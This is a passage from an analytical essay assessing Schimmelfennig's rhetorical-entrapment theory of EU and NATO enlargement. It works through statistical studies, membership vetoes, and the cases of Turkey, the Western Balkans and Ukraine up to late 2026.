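Lithuania is an exception, because on democratic merit alone it had at least as good a claim to an invitation as Estonia. The two countries had identical scores on the three political ratings, and in Polity, another dataset, Lithuania scored 10 out of 10 for democracy while Estonia scored only 8. The Commission said it left Lithuania out because its economy was comparatively weak.

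The economic ratings separate the invited countries from the waiting ones in all ten cases. Every invited country scored 2.38 or better, and every waiting country scored 2.50 or worse. The democratic transition ratings don't separate the two groups, because Estonia, which was invited, ties with Latvia and Lithuania, which had to wait. The economic result is consistent with Schimmelfennig's argument, since he counts a market economy among the community's liberal norms. But members worried about the cost of enlargement would also have preferred the candidates with the most reformed economies. The gap between the groups is also small, with only 0.12 points between Slovenia and Lithuania.

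### A larger test with three organizations

Ten countries at a single moment are too few to separate the effect of democracy from the effects of other factors that tend to accompany it. Schimmelfennig therefore built a database, described in *The event history of enlargement* (2003), a chapter of his book on the EU and NATO. The database covers the EU, NATO and the Council of Europe since their foundation, and up to 53 countries in the OSCE's broad definition of Europe. It records steps toward membership, such as setting up formal ties and joining, and steps away from it, such as withdrawal or expulsion.

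He analyzed these data with event history analysis, which follows each country over time and estimates how its characteristics raise or lower the chance of an event. The method also uses years without an event, so a dictatorship that spent thirty years outside the EU counts as evidence, as does a democracy that joined quickly.

The main result of *Liberal Community and Enlargement* (Schimmelfennig 2002) is that compliance with democratic standards was the only variable with a robust and statistically significant effect across the organizations, types of event and periods studied.

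Omer Orsun's *Book Review* (2010) raises several objections to the statistics in the 2003 book. Schimmelfennig wrote in the book that his other variables "mainly serve as controls" and that he was not trying to evaluate competing theories, so the results don't fairly test liberal norms against other explanations, such as trade. Orsun also points out that the religion variable separates Catholic, Orthodox and Muslim countries, so it can't show whether the EU favors Christian countries in general. That leaves open Sjursen's suggestion that the EU felt a duty toward countries it regarded as family.

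Orsun also objects that democracy was a formal condition of entry, so the result may show only that the organizations followed their own rules. Schimmelfennig's theory predicts that they would do so even when it was burdensome, but an average across many countries does not show which admissions were burdensome.

### Who applies and who gets in

A country has to want membership before a club can accept it, so a researcher who ignores which countries applied can mistake a difference in applications for a preference of the club. In an invented example, 9 of 12 democracies apply to a club but only 3 of 12 dictatorships do. The club ignores regime type and accepts two-thirds of the applicants from each group, so it admits 6 democracies and 2 dictatorships. Democracies are three times as likely to join, but only because more of them applied.

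Plümper, Schneider and Troeger (2006), in *The Politics of EU Eastern Enlargement*, dealt with this problem by using a Heckman selection model, which estimates two linked decisions together. In simplified form, the model is:

- a country applies if *a* + *b* × democracy + *c* × market reform + *u* is greater than zero;
- the EU accepts an applicant if *d* + *e* × observed reform + *v* is greater than zero.

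Here *u* and *v* stand for influences that the researchers can't measure, such as a prime minister's enthusiasm for Europe. That enthusiasm might make a country more likely both to apply and to succeed. Applicants would then differ from other countries in unmeasured ways, which would bias estimates from a study of applicants alone. The model corrects for this by estimating the correlation between *u* and *v*.

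Plümper and colleagues argue that the level of democracy and the extent of market reform determine whether a country applies. Acceptance depends largely on what the EU observes while the applicant carries out the reforms that EU law requires. Their data support the idea that uncontested reforms improve a country's chances, because such reforms signal that the relevant political parties back EU policy. A government may promise reforms just to get in, but if the opposition supports them too, a new government is less likely to undo them.

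Their result implies that democracy affects enlargement partly through candidates' decisions to apply, not only through members' decisions to admit them. Mattli and Plümper (2002) had already criticized most theories of enlargement for explaining only why the EU might accept new members, and had modeled how a country's demand for membership depends on its type of regime. But all ten eastern associates had applied by 1997, so the decision to apply does not explain why the EU chose Estonia over Lithuania, though it may explain why other post-communist countries were not candidates.

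### Why self-interest predicts the same pattern

Even a perfect correlation between democracy and admission would not show that shaming led members to admit democracies, because self-interested governments would also prefer democratic candidates. As Schimmelfennig acknowledges, an undemocratic member would make serious conflict more likely and decisions harder to reach. The most informative cases are therefore democracies whose entry would leave existing members worse off.

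Candidates may also have selfish reasons for joining. According to *Democratization and international organizations*, leaders of new democracies struggle to convince others that they will keep their reforms, because they are often tempted to reverse them to strengthen their own position. Joining an organization made up mainly of democracies helps make their promise believable. New democracies would then seek to join organizations like the EU and NATO even if the members were indifferent to liberal principles.

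The offer of membership can also lead countries to become democratic, which later makes democracy seem to explain their admission. Schimmelfennig and Scholtz (2008) studied 36 countries in the EU's eastern and Mediterranean neighborhood from 1988 to 2004 and found that EU conditions had a strong effect on democracy when they came with a prospect of membership. The EU could therefore have picked countries for their location or their markets, told them to become democratic and admitted those that did, and a later researcher would still find that it had admitted democracies.

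Some of this influence may have begun early. Bandelj, Finley and Radu's *Democracy in Central and Eastern Europe* (2015) examined eleven post-communist countries between 1990 and 2002 and found that signing a Europe Agreement had a more significant effect on democracy than the later membership negotiations. If so, the 1997 ratings partly reflected ties that the EU had already chosen to form. However, the direction of causation is hard to establish, since the Community signed its first agreements with Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, which were already reforming quickly.

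Orsun recommends statistical models that separate the effect of democracy on admission from the effect of admission on democracy. Such models could show whether democracy made admission more likely, but not whether members admitted democracies out of fear of embarrassment, a sense of duty or a preference for reliable partners.

### Fifty decisions on who may join

*EU Decision-making on Membership Eligibility* (Thomas and Statsch, 2018), a draft conference paper, tested a different version of the norms argument, that the EU's decisions followed whatever membership norm its leaders held at the time. In the paper's account, the norm required an applicant to be a non-communist European state from 1957 to 1961, a European parliamentary democracy from 1962 to 1969, and a European liberal democracy from 1970 until the consensus broke down in late 2005.

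One study lists 50 decisions between 1957 and 2017 on whether a country was eligible for membership. The EU found the country eligible in 39. For the 42 decisions made before the consensus broke down, the norm at the time clearly predicts an outcome, and by the study's count the prediction was correct in 33, or about 79 percent.

That result is less impressive when compared with always predicting "yes", which Thomas and Statsch note would be right in 78 percent of the 50 cases. Their list shows that 34 of the 42 earlier decisions were positive, so the same rule would have been right 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than predictions based on the norm. The comparison is approximate, because the draft's breakdown of the 42 cases contains more refusals than its list of decisions. Thomas and Statsch also ran two more demanding tests, which they say confirm that norms had a powerful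 effect that other factors can't explain. Thomas defends the same conclusion at book length in *The Limits of Europe*.

The level of democracy alone was a worse predictor. A rule that the EU accepts any country at least as democratic as its least democratic member predicted 29 of 48 decisions, or 60 percent. Requiring the members' average level of democracy instead reduced this to 44 percent. The apparent conflict with Schimmelfennig's finding arises because the two studies counted different decisions. These 48 concerned whether a country was eligible in principle, which the EU has often accepted long before the country was ready to join, while Schimmelfennig also counted the later steps.

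Because the EU nearly always says yes to the question of eligibility, its refusals are more informative.

### Eleven vetoes

In the debate published by Leuffen and colleagues, Sedelmeier looked for evidence against entrapment in the occasions when a member formally blocked a candidate. He drew two hypotheses from Schimmelfennig's book:

- members veto enlargement only for reasons consistent with the community's norms and basic values;
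- the only members that use vetoes they can't justify in this way are those that have themselves diverged from the community's identity.

A veto is clear evidence against the theory only if a committed liberal democracy blocks a candidate for reasons unrelated to shared norms. Sedelmeier included temporary vetoes and vetoes at any stage of accession.

| Dates | Club | Candidate | Blocked by | Objection fits shared norms? | Blocking state diverges from them? | Fits the theory? |
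|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | EC | Britain | France | Partly | No | Unclear |
| 1967 | EC | Britain | France | Partly | No | Unclear |
| 2008–2018 | NATO | North Macedonia | Greece | No | No | No |
| 2009–2018 | EU | North Macedonia | Greece | No | No | No |
| 2008–2009 | EU | Croatia | Slovenia | No | No | No |
| From 2009 | EU | Türkiye | Cyprus | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2019–2020 | EU | North Macedonia | France | No | No | No |
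| 2019–2020 | EU | Albania | France, Denmark, Netherlands | Partly | No | Unclear |
| 2020–2022 | EU | North Macedonia | Bulgaria | No | Partly | Unclear |
| 2022–2023 | NATO | Sweden | Türkiye | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2022–2024 | NATO | Sweden | Hungary | No | Yes | Yes |

His table therefore lists three episodes as consistent with the theory, four as inconsistent and four as unclear. In the text he also counts four contrary cases, but he treats Greece's two vetoes as one and adds Bulgaria's, which the table lists as unclear. Counting Greece's vetoes separately and Bulgaria's as contrary would give five cases against the theory and three for it.

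The evidence for the second hypothesis is weaker than these totals suggest. In seven of the eleven episodes, Sedelmeier finds no objection that fits shared norms. Under the theory, the blocking state in each of these should be an outlier, but only Türkiye and Hungary clearly were. Bulgaria was a doubtful case, and the other four vetoes came from governments that Sedelmeier regards as liberal democratic.

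The three successes are also weak evidence for entrapment over bargaining. Cyprus had a legitimate complaint, since Türkiye did not recognize it as a state and would not extend its EU association agreement to Cyprus, but Cyprus also had an obvious national interest in pressing it. A bargaining theorist would have expected Türkiye and Hungary to exploit their vetoes as well.

A list of vetoes leaves out the cases in which a government had something to lose but did not block a candidate. Sedelmeier says the proper measure would be how often members that feared a loss used their veto, but that it is very hard to establish which members feared one. The absence of a veto may also mean that a candidate gave in to an unspoken threat and accepted unequal terms, as earlier entrants did.

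### North Macedonia, Croatia and Sweden

North Macedonia was the target in four of the eleven episodes. Greece, which has a northern region called Macedonia, objected to its neighbor's use of the same name. It blocked the country's entry to NATO in 2008 and the start of EU talks in 2009, and relented only after the country agreed to rename itself. Entrapment should eventually pressure a member with an illegitimate objection into giving way. Instead, North Macedonia gave way after ten years, as one would expect if it needed the agreement more than Greece did.

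President Macron of France then refused to open EU talks with North Macedonia until the EU had reformed its enlargement process. (Sedelmeier dates this veto to 2018 in his text but to 2019–2020 in his table.) Macron also said the EU's institutions needed strengthening first, which resembles the 1990s argument about deepening. Sedelmeier finds this an unconvincing reason not to begin talks, because talks take years and leave plenty of time for reform.

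France blocked Albania at the same time, but in that case Macron could cite insufficient action against corruption and organized crime. Denmark and the Netherlands joined the veto against Albania but not the one against North Macedonia. This is weak evidence that legitimacy matters, since other states joined France only where it had a respectable argument. Denmark and the Netherlands may also have had their own reasons for caution about Albania.

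Bulgaria then used its veto, demanding constitutional guarantees for the Bulgarian minority in North Macedonia and disputing that the country's language and identity were distinct. Sedelmeier considers these demands illegitimate but hesitates to count the veto against the theory, because Bulgaria was among the EU's more troubled democracies. This exemption is generous, because Greece had used its veto in much the same way without any such democratic weakness. Bulgaria's weakness may therefore have had little to do with its behavior.

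Slovenia stopped Croatia from opening new negotiating chapters in 2008 because of a dispute over their maritime border. Croatia joined in 2013, so the veto delayed enlargement without preventing it.

Sweden was a long-established democracy, and nobody could plausibly say it fell short of NATO's values. Türkiye wanted Sweden to act against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed Kurdish group. It also wanted the United States to authorize a sale of F-16 fighter jets and the EU to revive Türkiye's membership bid. Hungary gave its allies no substantive reason for delaying, but told its public that it was responding to Swedish criticism of Hungarian democracy.

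Sedelmeier counts both vetoes as consistent with the theory because both governments had moved far from NATO's liberal democratic identity. Risse thinks the same events show the limits of entrapment. He writes that appeals to shared values had no effect on either government and that the deals that ended the dispute were "purely transactional". The two judgments are compatible, because the theory correctly identifies governments that are hard to shame, but explaining how Sweden joined requires looking at the bargaining.

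The Greek and Slovenian vetoes would count most heavily against entrapment if they did those governments no harm. But Sedelmeier's data don't measure how a veto affected the government that used it, so they can't show whether Greece lost standing and thought the dispute over Macedonia's name was worth it, or lost almost nothing.

### Opposition without a formal veto

Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are rare and give a distorted picture. Members more often voice opposition informally during discussions, and the EU's institutions then avoid proposing a decision that someone might block. At least once a year, the members also decide collectively not to give some country a membership prospect or not to advance its talks.

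He concedes that some of these refusals would add to the evidence against him, including the EU's long unwillingness to offer Ukraine a prospect of membership. Many others would support him, because the countries did not meet liberal democratic standards. A complete test would also include the decisions in favor of enlargement. He suggests extending his statistical analysis, which ended in the early 2000s, by twenty years.

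He also uses Thomas's periods to explain the contrary cases. All four in Sedelmeier's table began in 2008 or later, after the liberal democratic consensus had broken down, and France's two vetoes of British membership came before that consensus had formed. The table lists no formal veto between 1970 and 2005, when the norm was supposedly strongest.

This is a reasonable defense, but it limits the theory to about 35 years of EU history. His point about informal opposition also weakens it, because if governments usually obstruct candidates without casting a formal veto, the absence of formal vetoes in those years is weak evidence that norms restrained them. Italy obstructed Slovenia over nationalized property in the middle of the period, between 1994 and 1996. Sedelmeier did not include this among the eleven episodes because he counted only the stages of accession, and Italy was blocking an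 association agreement.

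## What was said about Turkey, the Western Balkans and Ukraine after 2004

Schimmelfennig built his theory of rhetorical entrapment on the admission of Central and Eastern European countries, so later cases are fairer tests of it. Turkey, the Western Balkan states and Ukraine could all invoke some earlier promise by the EU's members, but only Croatia had joined by December 2026.

### Turkey before and after 2005

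The promise to Turkey (officially Türkiye since 2022) was older than any made to an eastern candidate. Its 1963 association agreement with the Community provided for possible membership, and Turkey applied in 1987. In 1999 the EU's leaders made it a candidate that would join "on the basis of the same criteria" as the other candidates. In 2002 they said they would open negotiations "without delay" if they found in December 2004 that Turkey met the political criteria.

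Turkey then did much of what EU leaders had asked. Its parliament abolished the death penalty, allowed broadcasting in Kurdish and reduced the army's role in politics. Governments that disliked the idea of Turkish membership now had to explain why the EU should not keep a promise that had set conditions and a date. In December 2004 EU leaders agreed that Turkey had done enough and set 3 October 2005 as the date to open membership talks.

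Austria held out longest. It wanted the negotiating mandate to name an alternative to full membership, and it gave way only on the day the talks with Turkey were due to open. This looks like entrapment, but Austria may have received something in return, because the EU opened talks with Croatia on the same day, as Austria had wanted. The doubters also obtained a sentence calling the talks with Turkey "an open-ended process" with no guaranteed outcome.

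After that the pressure stopped working. In 2006 the members suspended eight negotiating chapters because Turkey would not open its ports to ships from Cyprus. From 2007 France under President Nicolas Sarkozy, who had campaigned against Turkish membership, blocked several more. Cyprus added its own vetoes in 2009. By the time the EU froze the talks in 2018, the two sides had opened 16 chapters and provisionally closed one.

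Schimmelfennig, replying to his critics in Leuffen and colleagues, gives two general reasons why entrapment weakened after 2005. Candidates in south-eastern and eastern Europe never became as liberal and democratic as the Central European countries were when they joined. Governments also learned that enlargement could lose them votes when French voters rejected the EU's Constitutional Treaty in 2005. He also accepts Thomas's finding that members began to argue about religious culture and how many newcomers the EU could absorb.

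In Turkey's case, the timing suggests that politics inside the member states mattered. France, Cyprus and other members had blocked most of the chapters by the end of 2009, before Turkey's steepest democratic decline gave them a good democratic reason to do so. Cyprus at least had a respectable objection, since Turkey did not recognize it. Sarkozy promised to go back on a commitment his predecessor had signed, and voters still elected him. France had also amended its constitution in 2005 to require a referendum on most future admissions, so a president could say that the voters would decide and that his promises could not bind them.

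The members' promise also changed. In 2002 they had committed themselves to one decision on one date, and a refusal would have been obvious. Once talks had begun, they had only to keep negotiating, and a government could block a chapter without saying that Turkey would never join. Entrapment may have worked up to 2005 partly because it required so little of the reluctant members.

### The promise to the Western Balkans

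At a summit in Thessaloniki in June 2003, the EU's leaders declared that "the future of the Balkans is within the European Union", but they gave no date. Two decades later, Croatia was the only state in the region to have joined, although the EU had repeated the promise many times.

The candidates were partly responsible for their slow progress toward membership. Dimitrova, in Leuffen and colleagues, writes that governments in the region were slow and reluctant to carry out the necessary reforms. As long as a candidate's courts were weak, a member could legitimately say "not yet". But reform did not reliably help. North Macedonia faced two further vetoes after it changed its name.

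Hardly any government had to break the promise to the Balkans publicly. The EU institutions usually avoid proposing decisions that a member might veto. This is sensible diplomacy, but it also means that no government has to refuse in public, so the promise stays in force without anyone acting on it.

The invented example used earlier to explain the trap shows how this might last for decades. The brakeman lost 4 units from accession, and each year of delay reduced the weight of a loss by about an eighth, so such a government gains about half a unit by putting accession off for a year. If it loses less than that by looking inconsistent for a year, it will delay, then face the same choice and make the same decision the next year. The earlier example assumed that the loss from refusing grew at each step. In the Balkans, the members repeated their commitment without taking further steps, and the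 repetition seems to have added little to what they lost by delaying.

Shaming also requires the obstructing government to bear most of the damage. Dimitrova writes that the vetoes against North Macedonia hurt the EU's credibility, which is a loss all the members share. A government that blocks a neighbor over a bilateral dispute therefore bears only part of the damage but gets the whole benefit if it wins.

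In the same debate, Sandra Lavenex uses the term "organized hypocrisy" for a gap of this kind that an institution comes to tolerate. She applies it to the EU's treatment of refugees, because the EU professes a duty to protect them but also invests heavily in keeping them from reaching its territory to claim that protection. Schimmelfennig answers that the EU promised membership to European states, not to refugees, so nobody can use the membership norm to expose this hypocrisy. His answer is fair for refugees, but it does not cover the Balkan states, which the promise plainly included.

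The EU's promise to the Balkan countries became more awkward once Ukraine had overtaken them. In August 2023 Charles Michel, president of the European Council, told a conference in Slovenia that the Balkan countries had started towards EU membership more than twenty years earlier. He said it was time "to get rid of the ambiguities" and urged the EU to be ready for new members by 2030. Serbia's minister for European integration complained that the EU had never moved as fast for the Balkans as it had for Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia.

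Some progress followed. Albania and North Macedonia began accession talks in 2022, Bosnia and Herzegovina became a candidate that December, and in March 2024 EU leaders agreed to open talks with it. The members seem to have been more embarrassed by the comparison with a newer applicant than by how long their promise had gone unfulfilled, though fear of Russian influence in the region would also have given them reason to act.

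In *Rhetorical Entrapment and EU Enlargement after the war in Ukraine*, Borges Carvalho and Vieira studied EU documents and statements on Bosnia from 2022 to 2026. They argue that the EU stepped up its rhetoric on enlargement while giving less priority to a structured and credible path to accession. They also argue that it came to treat enlargement as a way of managing risk, much as it had during the region's wars in the 1990s.

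The latest news is mixed. Montenegro was trying to finish its negotiations by the end of 2026, and Albania was closing chapters. The New Union Post's *The month of truth for historic 2026 of EU accession is here* (2026) estimated that the EU might have opened or closed 103 chapters by the end of December, including Moldova's and Ukraine's. The outlet also reported that leaders at the EU–Western Balkans summit in November had taken four hours to adopt a "modest declaration", and that drafts of the EU's 2028–2034 budget made deep cuts to enlargement funding.

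### Zelenskyy's appeals and the EU's replies

Ukraine could make a weaker case for membership than Turkey or the Western Balkans, because the EU had never promised to admit it. The EU designed its neighborhood policy of 2004 and its Eastern Partnership of 2009 for countries it did not expect to admit. After Dutch voters rejected Ukraine's association agreement in an advisory referendum, the Netherlands ratified it only once all the members had agreed to an addendum stating that the agreement gave Ukraine no prospect of joining.

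Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and within days President Volodymyr Zelenskyy applied for EU membership, which no country at war had ever done. The Commission delivered its opinion in June, barely two months after Ukraine had returned its questionnaire. The same month, the European Council made Ukraine and Moldova candidates and declared that "the future of these countries and their citizens lies within the European Union", almost the same words EU leaders had used about the Balkans in 2003.

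Dimitrova asked why governments that had been unenthusiastic agreed. Admitting Ukraine would be expensive because it has a great deal of farmland and would need rebuilding, and its entry would also change the balance of votes. The same concerns had made members reluctant to enlarge in the 1990s.

She argues that Zelenskyy used rhetorical action across his wartime speeches. He adapted his arguments to each audience. He told the European Parliament that Ukraine was defending the European way of life, and he spoke to the British parliament of the "strong British character" and of two peoples who had overcome their fear of war. In his speeches to the EU, he argued that Ukraine shares Europe's values, is fighting for them, and therefore belongs in the Union.

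EU leaders began to repeat the argument. Two weeks after the invasion, they declared at Versailles that "Ukraine belongs to our European family". On 9 May, Michel told Zelenskyy that Ukrainians were fighting for their homeland and for "our common European principles, values and democratic rights". Commission President Ursula von der Leyen later said that the EU would stand up for Ukraine as it stood up for fundamental rights. Dimitrova counts Michel's 2030 target as a sign of entrapment, because naming a date is a strong commitment.

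These quotations are better evidence that EU leaders adopted Zelenskyy's argument than that it trapped anyone. Michel and von der Leyen had no vote on Ukraine's candidacy, and neither had shown much sign of opposing it. Several of the strongest statements also date from 2023, when Ukraine was already a candidate.

Zelenskyy's exchange with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, comes closer to what the theory describes. In the spring of 2022 Rutte gave a noncommittal speech to the Ukrainian parliament. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement?*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, reports that Zelenskyy then said he had asked Rutte to state publicly whether the Netherlands saw no place for Ukraine in the EU. A skeptical government could hold its doubts comfortably in private, but Zelenskyy was asking it to admit them publicly while Russian troops were on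 Ukrainian soil. The Netherlands joined the unanimous decision in June. Only Dutch cabinet papers could show whether its position changed because of that challenge, the war itself or the views of other members.

Poland strongly supported Ukraine's membership, but when cheap Ukrainian grain led Polish farmers to protest, it banned the imports in September 2023, as Hungary and Slovakia did. In supporting enlargement while protecting its own producers, Poland resembled the brakemen of the 1990s, which had endorsed enlargement but fought over beef.

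### Can security alone explain 2022?

An alternative explanation is that the EU acted out of fear of Russia. Dimitrova agrees that the war was necessary for the decision but doubts that it was sufficient.

Her best argument is that earlier threats did not speed up enlargement. The EU could already see Russian and Chinese influence growing in the Western Balkans, and it revised its enlargement strategy there in 2018 and 2020, but no candidate moved toward membership any faster. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the EU still offered Ukraine no prospect of membership. She adds that the United States, Britain and Canada helped Ukraine defend itself without offering it a place in any union, so the EU could have sent weapons and money without offering membership. For security, Ukraine itself looked first to military aid and to NATO.

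She also compares Ukraine with Georgia, which Russia invaded in 2008. Georgian leaders did not link their country's defense to European democracy nearly as powerfully, and the EU responded with much less determination.

A defender of the security explanation can answer most of this by pointing out that the invasion of 2022 was far larger than anything before it, and that governments may respond to a danger only when it passes some threshold. The war in Georgia lasted five days, which left its president little time for a campaign of speeches. Comparing Georgia with Ukraine therefore cannot separate the effect of Georgia's rhetoric from the effect of a shorter and more distant war.

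The argument about alternatives is harder to dismiss. Candidate status gave Ukraine no soldiers and no guarantee of defense, so a government interested only in military security had little reason to choose it. But it also committed the members to no date and no money, and any of them could still stop the process later. A government that wanted to show solidarity while committing itself to little might have chosen it without feeling trapped.

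### From democratic standards to defending Europe's order

Schimmelfennig accepts Dimitrova's account of the rhetoric but thinks the principle behind it has changed. In the 1990s, a state earned its claim to membership by becoming a liberal democracy. In his view, the membership norm has shifted, so that a country now earns its claim by standing up for the order that emerged in Europe after 1989 and refusing to be drawn into a Russian sphere of influence. He compares this norm to the EU's original anti-communist one.

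He cites V-Dem, a research project that scores countries on liberal democracy, which found no overall improvement among the candidates before the 2022 decisions. Only Moldova scored close to Croatia, the newest member. He also notes that the EU did not discuss whether Ukraine and the others had made significant progress on reform when it justified those decisions, and that Zelenskyy spoke much more about defending freedom than about fighting corruption.

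Schimmelfennig argues that enlargement makes more sense as a way for a community to decide who belongs to it than as a military answer to Russia, which he considers inefficient. He does not regard the new norm as disguised security policy. In his view, Ukraine had shown the strongest possible commitment by fighting for its survival in Europe's name, and continuing to criticize its reform deficits would have looked "pedantic". He expects those deficits to return to the center of the debate if the military threat recedes or accession comes near.

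This preserves entrapment as an explanation by changing the norm involved. If researchers infer the norm from the EU's decisions, however, every decision will appear to follow it. A well-governed candidate that wanted close relations with Moscow would provide an independent test, since the older norm would favor admitting it and the newer one would not.

Sedelmeier writes that the worst outcome for the theory would be if geopolitical pressure made the EU compromise on democracy when a candidate falls short. Bosnia gives some grounds for this concern, because observers attributed its candidate status to geopolitics rather than its record.

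### What changed in the speeches

Quotations from leaders can be unrepresentative, so other researchers have analysed whole collections of speeches. In *The geopolitical turn in enlargement discourse*, Hunter, Wunsch and Bélanger hand-coded more than 1,700 statements about enlargement from European Parliament debates between 2019 and 2024 as supportive, conditionally supportive or opposed. They then compared the periods before and after the invasion.

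Support grew mainly among members who already leaned toward enlargement. They also applied the argument for Ukraine to other countries, most strongly to Moldova and Georgia, less to the Western Balkans, and least to Turkey. Members discussed Turkey less often than before. Those from Central and Eastern Europe argued hardest for consistency, saying that the EU could not champion Ukraine while neglecting its neighbors.

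Radical parties of the left and right did not change their views. In the first months, some on the radical right urged caution about making Ukraine a candidate, but then they stopped talking about it. After June 2022, members of Identity and Democracy, a radical-right group, referred to Ukraine only eight times in the statements that Hunter and colleagues coded. This was fewer than any other party family, although the group had organized several plenary debates on the country.

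Hunter and colleagues call this avoidance and contrast it with entrapment. The two look alike from outside because in both cases an opponent stays silent without changing its mind. Schimmelfennig's brakemen kept quiet because they had endorsed the principle themselves, whereas Identity and Democracy had made no such commitment and fell silent as public support for Ukraine consolidated. If public opinion can produce the same silence as past promises, the silence of the 1990s is a little weaker as evidence of entrapment than it seemed, although the public felt much less strongly about enlargement then.

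The members who did become more committed already supported Ukraine, so nobody had to shame them. Their behavior fits Schimmelfennig's idea less well than Sedelmeier's idea that people bind themselves by their own arguments. Members of the European Parliament can also be generous more easily because they do not negotiate the terms of an accession treaty or draw up national budgets, although they can reject the treaty at the end.

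In *Framing wartime enlargement*, Scicluna found 52 speeches between late 2019 and 2024 in which Commission President von der Leyen mentioned enlargement. Von der Leyen gave 45 of them after the invasion, roughly five times as many per month as before. Scicluna also found that only one of six party-group manifestos mentioned enlargement before the 2019 European election, while all six did in 2024.

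The way enlargement was framed changed far less than how often it was mentioned. In nearly four out of five of those speeches, von der Leyen stressed that progress depends on how well each country meets the accession criteria. Every manifesto that Scicluna examined in 2024 said the same, and none proposed a faster route. Von der Leyen barely mentioned enlargement in her 2025 State of the Union address, and Scicluna thinks the peak of wartime advocacy may have passed.

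Schimmelfennig's new norm and Scicluna's finding are compatible if they apply to different stages of accession. Resistance to Russia got Ukraine accepted as a candidate, and the members kept the merit-based language for everything that followed. A reluctant government can use that language to keep finding respectable reasons to wait, but it would struggle to justify further delay if a candidate met all the criteria.

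In 2023, von der Leyen also undercut the old argument for deepening the EU before enlarging it by saying that enlargement could go ahead without changing the treaties.

### Orbán leaves the room

In December 2023 the European Council decided to open accession negotiations with Ukraine and Moldova. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, had threatened for weeks to veto this, but he left the room and the other 26 leaders agreed unanimously, the first time a decision of this kind had been made this way.

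The Commission had just released €10.2 billion that it had frozen over Hungary's violations of the rule of law. Officially, Hungary had qualified for the money by reforming its courts. Dimitrova describes the release as part of the deal behind Orbán's compromise, and thinks there are good reasons to see his vetoes as a way of extracting funds.

Moral pressure had little to do with Orbán's decision to leave the room at the December 2023 summit, which let the EU agree to open accession talks with Ukraine. Zelenskyy had shamed him by name in 2022, challenging him to visit the memorial in Budapest to Jews murdered on the bank of the Danube during the Holocaust. This had no visible effect, which is unsurprising because Orbán drew his support at home from defying Brussels. Bargaining explains the summit better, since he held a veto and received at least part of what he demanded. By leaving the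 room, he could still tell Hungarian voters that he had never agreed.

The payment secured one decision but not Hungary's lasting consent. The Jakarta Post's *EU envoys agree to first phase of membership talks for Ukraine, Moldova* (2026) reports that negotiations could not start in earnest because Orbán's government continued to oppose Ukraine's bid. Moldova also had to wait, although it had the best democratic scores of the group and Hungary's dispute was with Ukraine.

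### Hungary after Orbán

In 2026 Hungarian voters replaced Orbán's government with one led by Péter Magyar. If Orbán had resisted Ukraine's accession only because he rejected the EU's values, a successor closer to those values should have been easier to persuade.

Hungary's new government lifted its veto, but first asked for an agreement on the rights of Ukraine's Hungarian minority. Jozwiak's *Ukraine, Moldova To Start EU Accession Talks After Minority Rights Breakthrough* reported that Hungarian and Ukrainian diplomats reached one on 3 June, which ended two years of vetoes. The EU opened talks with Ukraine and Moldova on 15 June. In October it opened two more clusters of chapters, and Euronews' *EU opens two more Ukraine accession clusters as Hungary lifts veto* (2026) again linked Hungary's consent to an agreement on minority rights. That brought the total to 24 of 33 chapters, according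 to The New Union Post's *Ukraine and Moldova are 9 steps away from the EU final stage* (2026).

Fair treatment of minorities is one of the Copenhagen criteria, so Magyar was bargaining over an issue that EU principles allowed a member to raise. By Sedelmeier's standard his objection was legitimate, even if it also suited Hungarian interests.

Hungary's next veto had no such justification. Zoria's *Ukraine’s last two EU negotiation blocks stay shut* (2026) reported that in late October Hungary was still refusing to open the last two clusters, which cover agriculture and the environment. On 20 November, PRO TV Chișinău's *Ungaria renunță la obiecții și permite avansarea negocierilor de aderare la UE* (2026), citing European diplomats, reported that Hungary had withdrawn its objections. Hungary had never explained them, but the diplomats suspected that its new government did not want to look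 too friendly to Kyiv at home.

This modestly supports entrapment. A government that wanted its partners' respect maintained an objection it could justify until it got an agreement, but within weeks dropped one it could not justify. However, nobody has reported what other governments said to Magyar, and he may simply have waited until the domestic risk was smaller. When Hungary withdrew its objections, the 27 members' ambassadors still had to agree on a common position, and ministers had to approve it, before the last two clusters could open.

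The EU may also stop treating Ukraine and Moldova as a pair. Euronews' *EU sets stage for decoupling Moldova's accession bid from Ukraine's* (2026) reported in June that the EU was preparing for that possibility. Separating them would let Moldova advance on its own record, but a government that objected only to Ukraine would have fewer reasons not to voice its objection.

### NATO's promise to Ukraine

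NATO made its promise first. At Bucharest in April 2008, the United States wanted to give Ukraine and Georgia a formal plan for preparing to join, but Germany and France objected. The allies settled on a declaration that the two countries "will become members of NATO", without giving them a plan or a date.

| Year | Ukraine and the EU | Ukraine and NATO |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No prospect of membership | Allies declare that Ukraine will become a member |
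| 2022 | Applies in February; becomes a candidate in June | Applies for accelerated entry in September |
| 2023 | Leaders agree to open negotiations | Allies will invite Ukraine "when Allies agree and conditions are met" |
| 2024 | Hungary blocks substantive talks | Allies call Ukraine's path to membership "irreversible" |
| 2026 | 24 of 33 chapters open by October | No consensus on an invitation |

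The allies' wording on Ukraine grew stronger over sixteen years, as the theory would predict, but they never invited it to join. On 23 November 2026 Rutte, now NATO's secretary general, told the alliance's parliamentary assembly in Berlin that Ukraine had a prospect of membership but that the allies were not unanimous. News.at's *Rutte* (2026) adds that the United States had opposed Ukraine's entry in recent years. A week later Rutte again called the path irreversible and noted the lack of consensus, according to Vedomosti's *Рютте* (2026).

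Differences in what enlargement demands of existing members explain much of the contrast with the EU. If NATO admitted Ukraine during the war, its members could immediately owe Ukraine military help against a nuclear power. The EU's demands lie years ahead and depend on terms that the members have yet to negotiate, so a government that gives less weight to the future can accept them more easily. The EU can also offer many steps before membership that demand little of its members. NATO has few such steps, and once it has promised membership and called the path irreversible, it has almost nothing left to offer except the invitation.

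NATO's reluctant members can also reasonably argue that a country at war would not meet Article 10's requirement that new members be able to contribute to North Atlantic security. This argument was weaker between 2008 and 2014, when Ukraine was at peace, although its government was not seeking to join for most of that period.

Zelenskyy's appeal to the same assembly was quite unlike his early speeches to the EU. He asked why nobody would say aloud what so many people were thinking, and whether membership would not be cheaper and more reliable than guarantees that only resembled Article 5. He also said that NATO needed Ukraine. These arguments appealed to the allies' interests, and he may have judged that they had heard enough about values.

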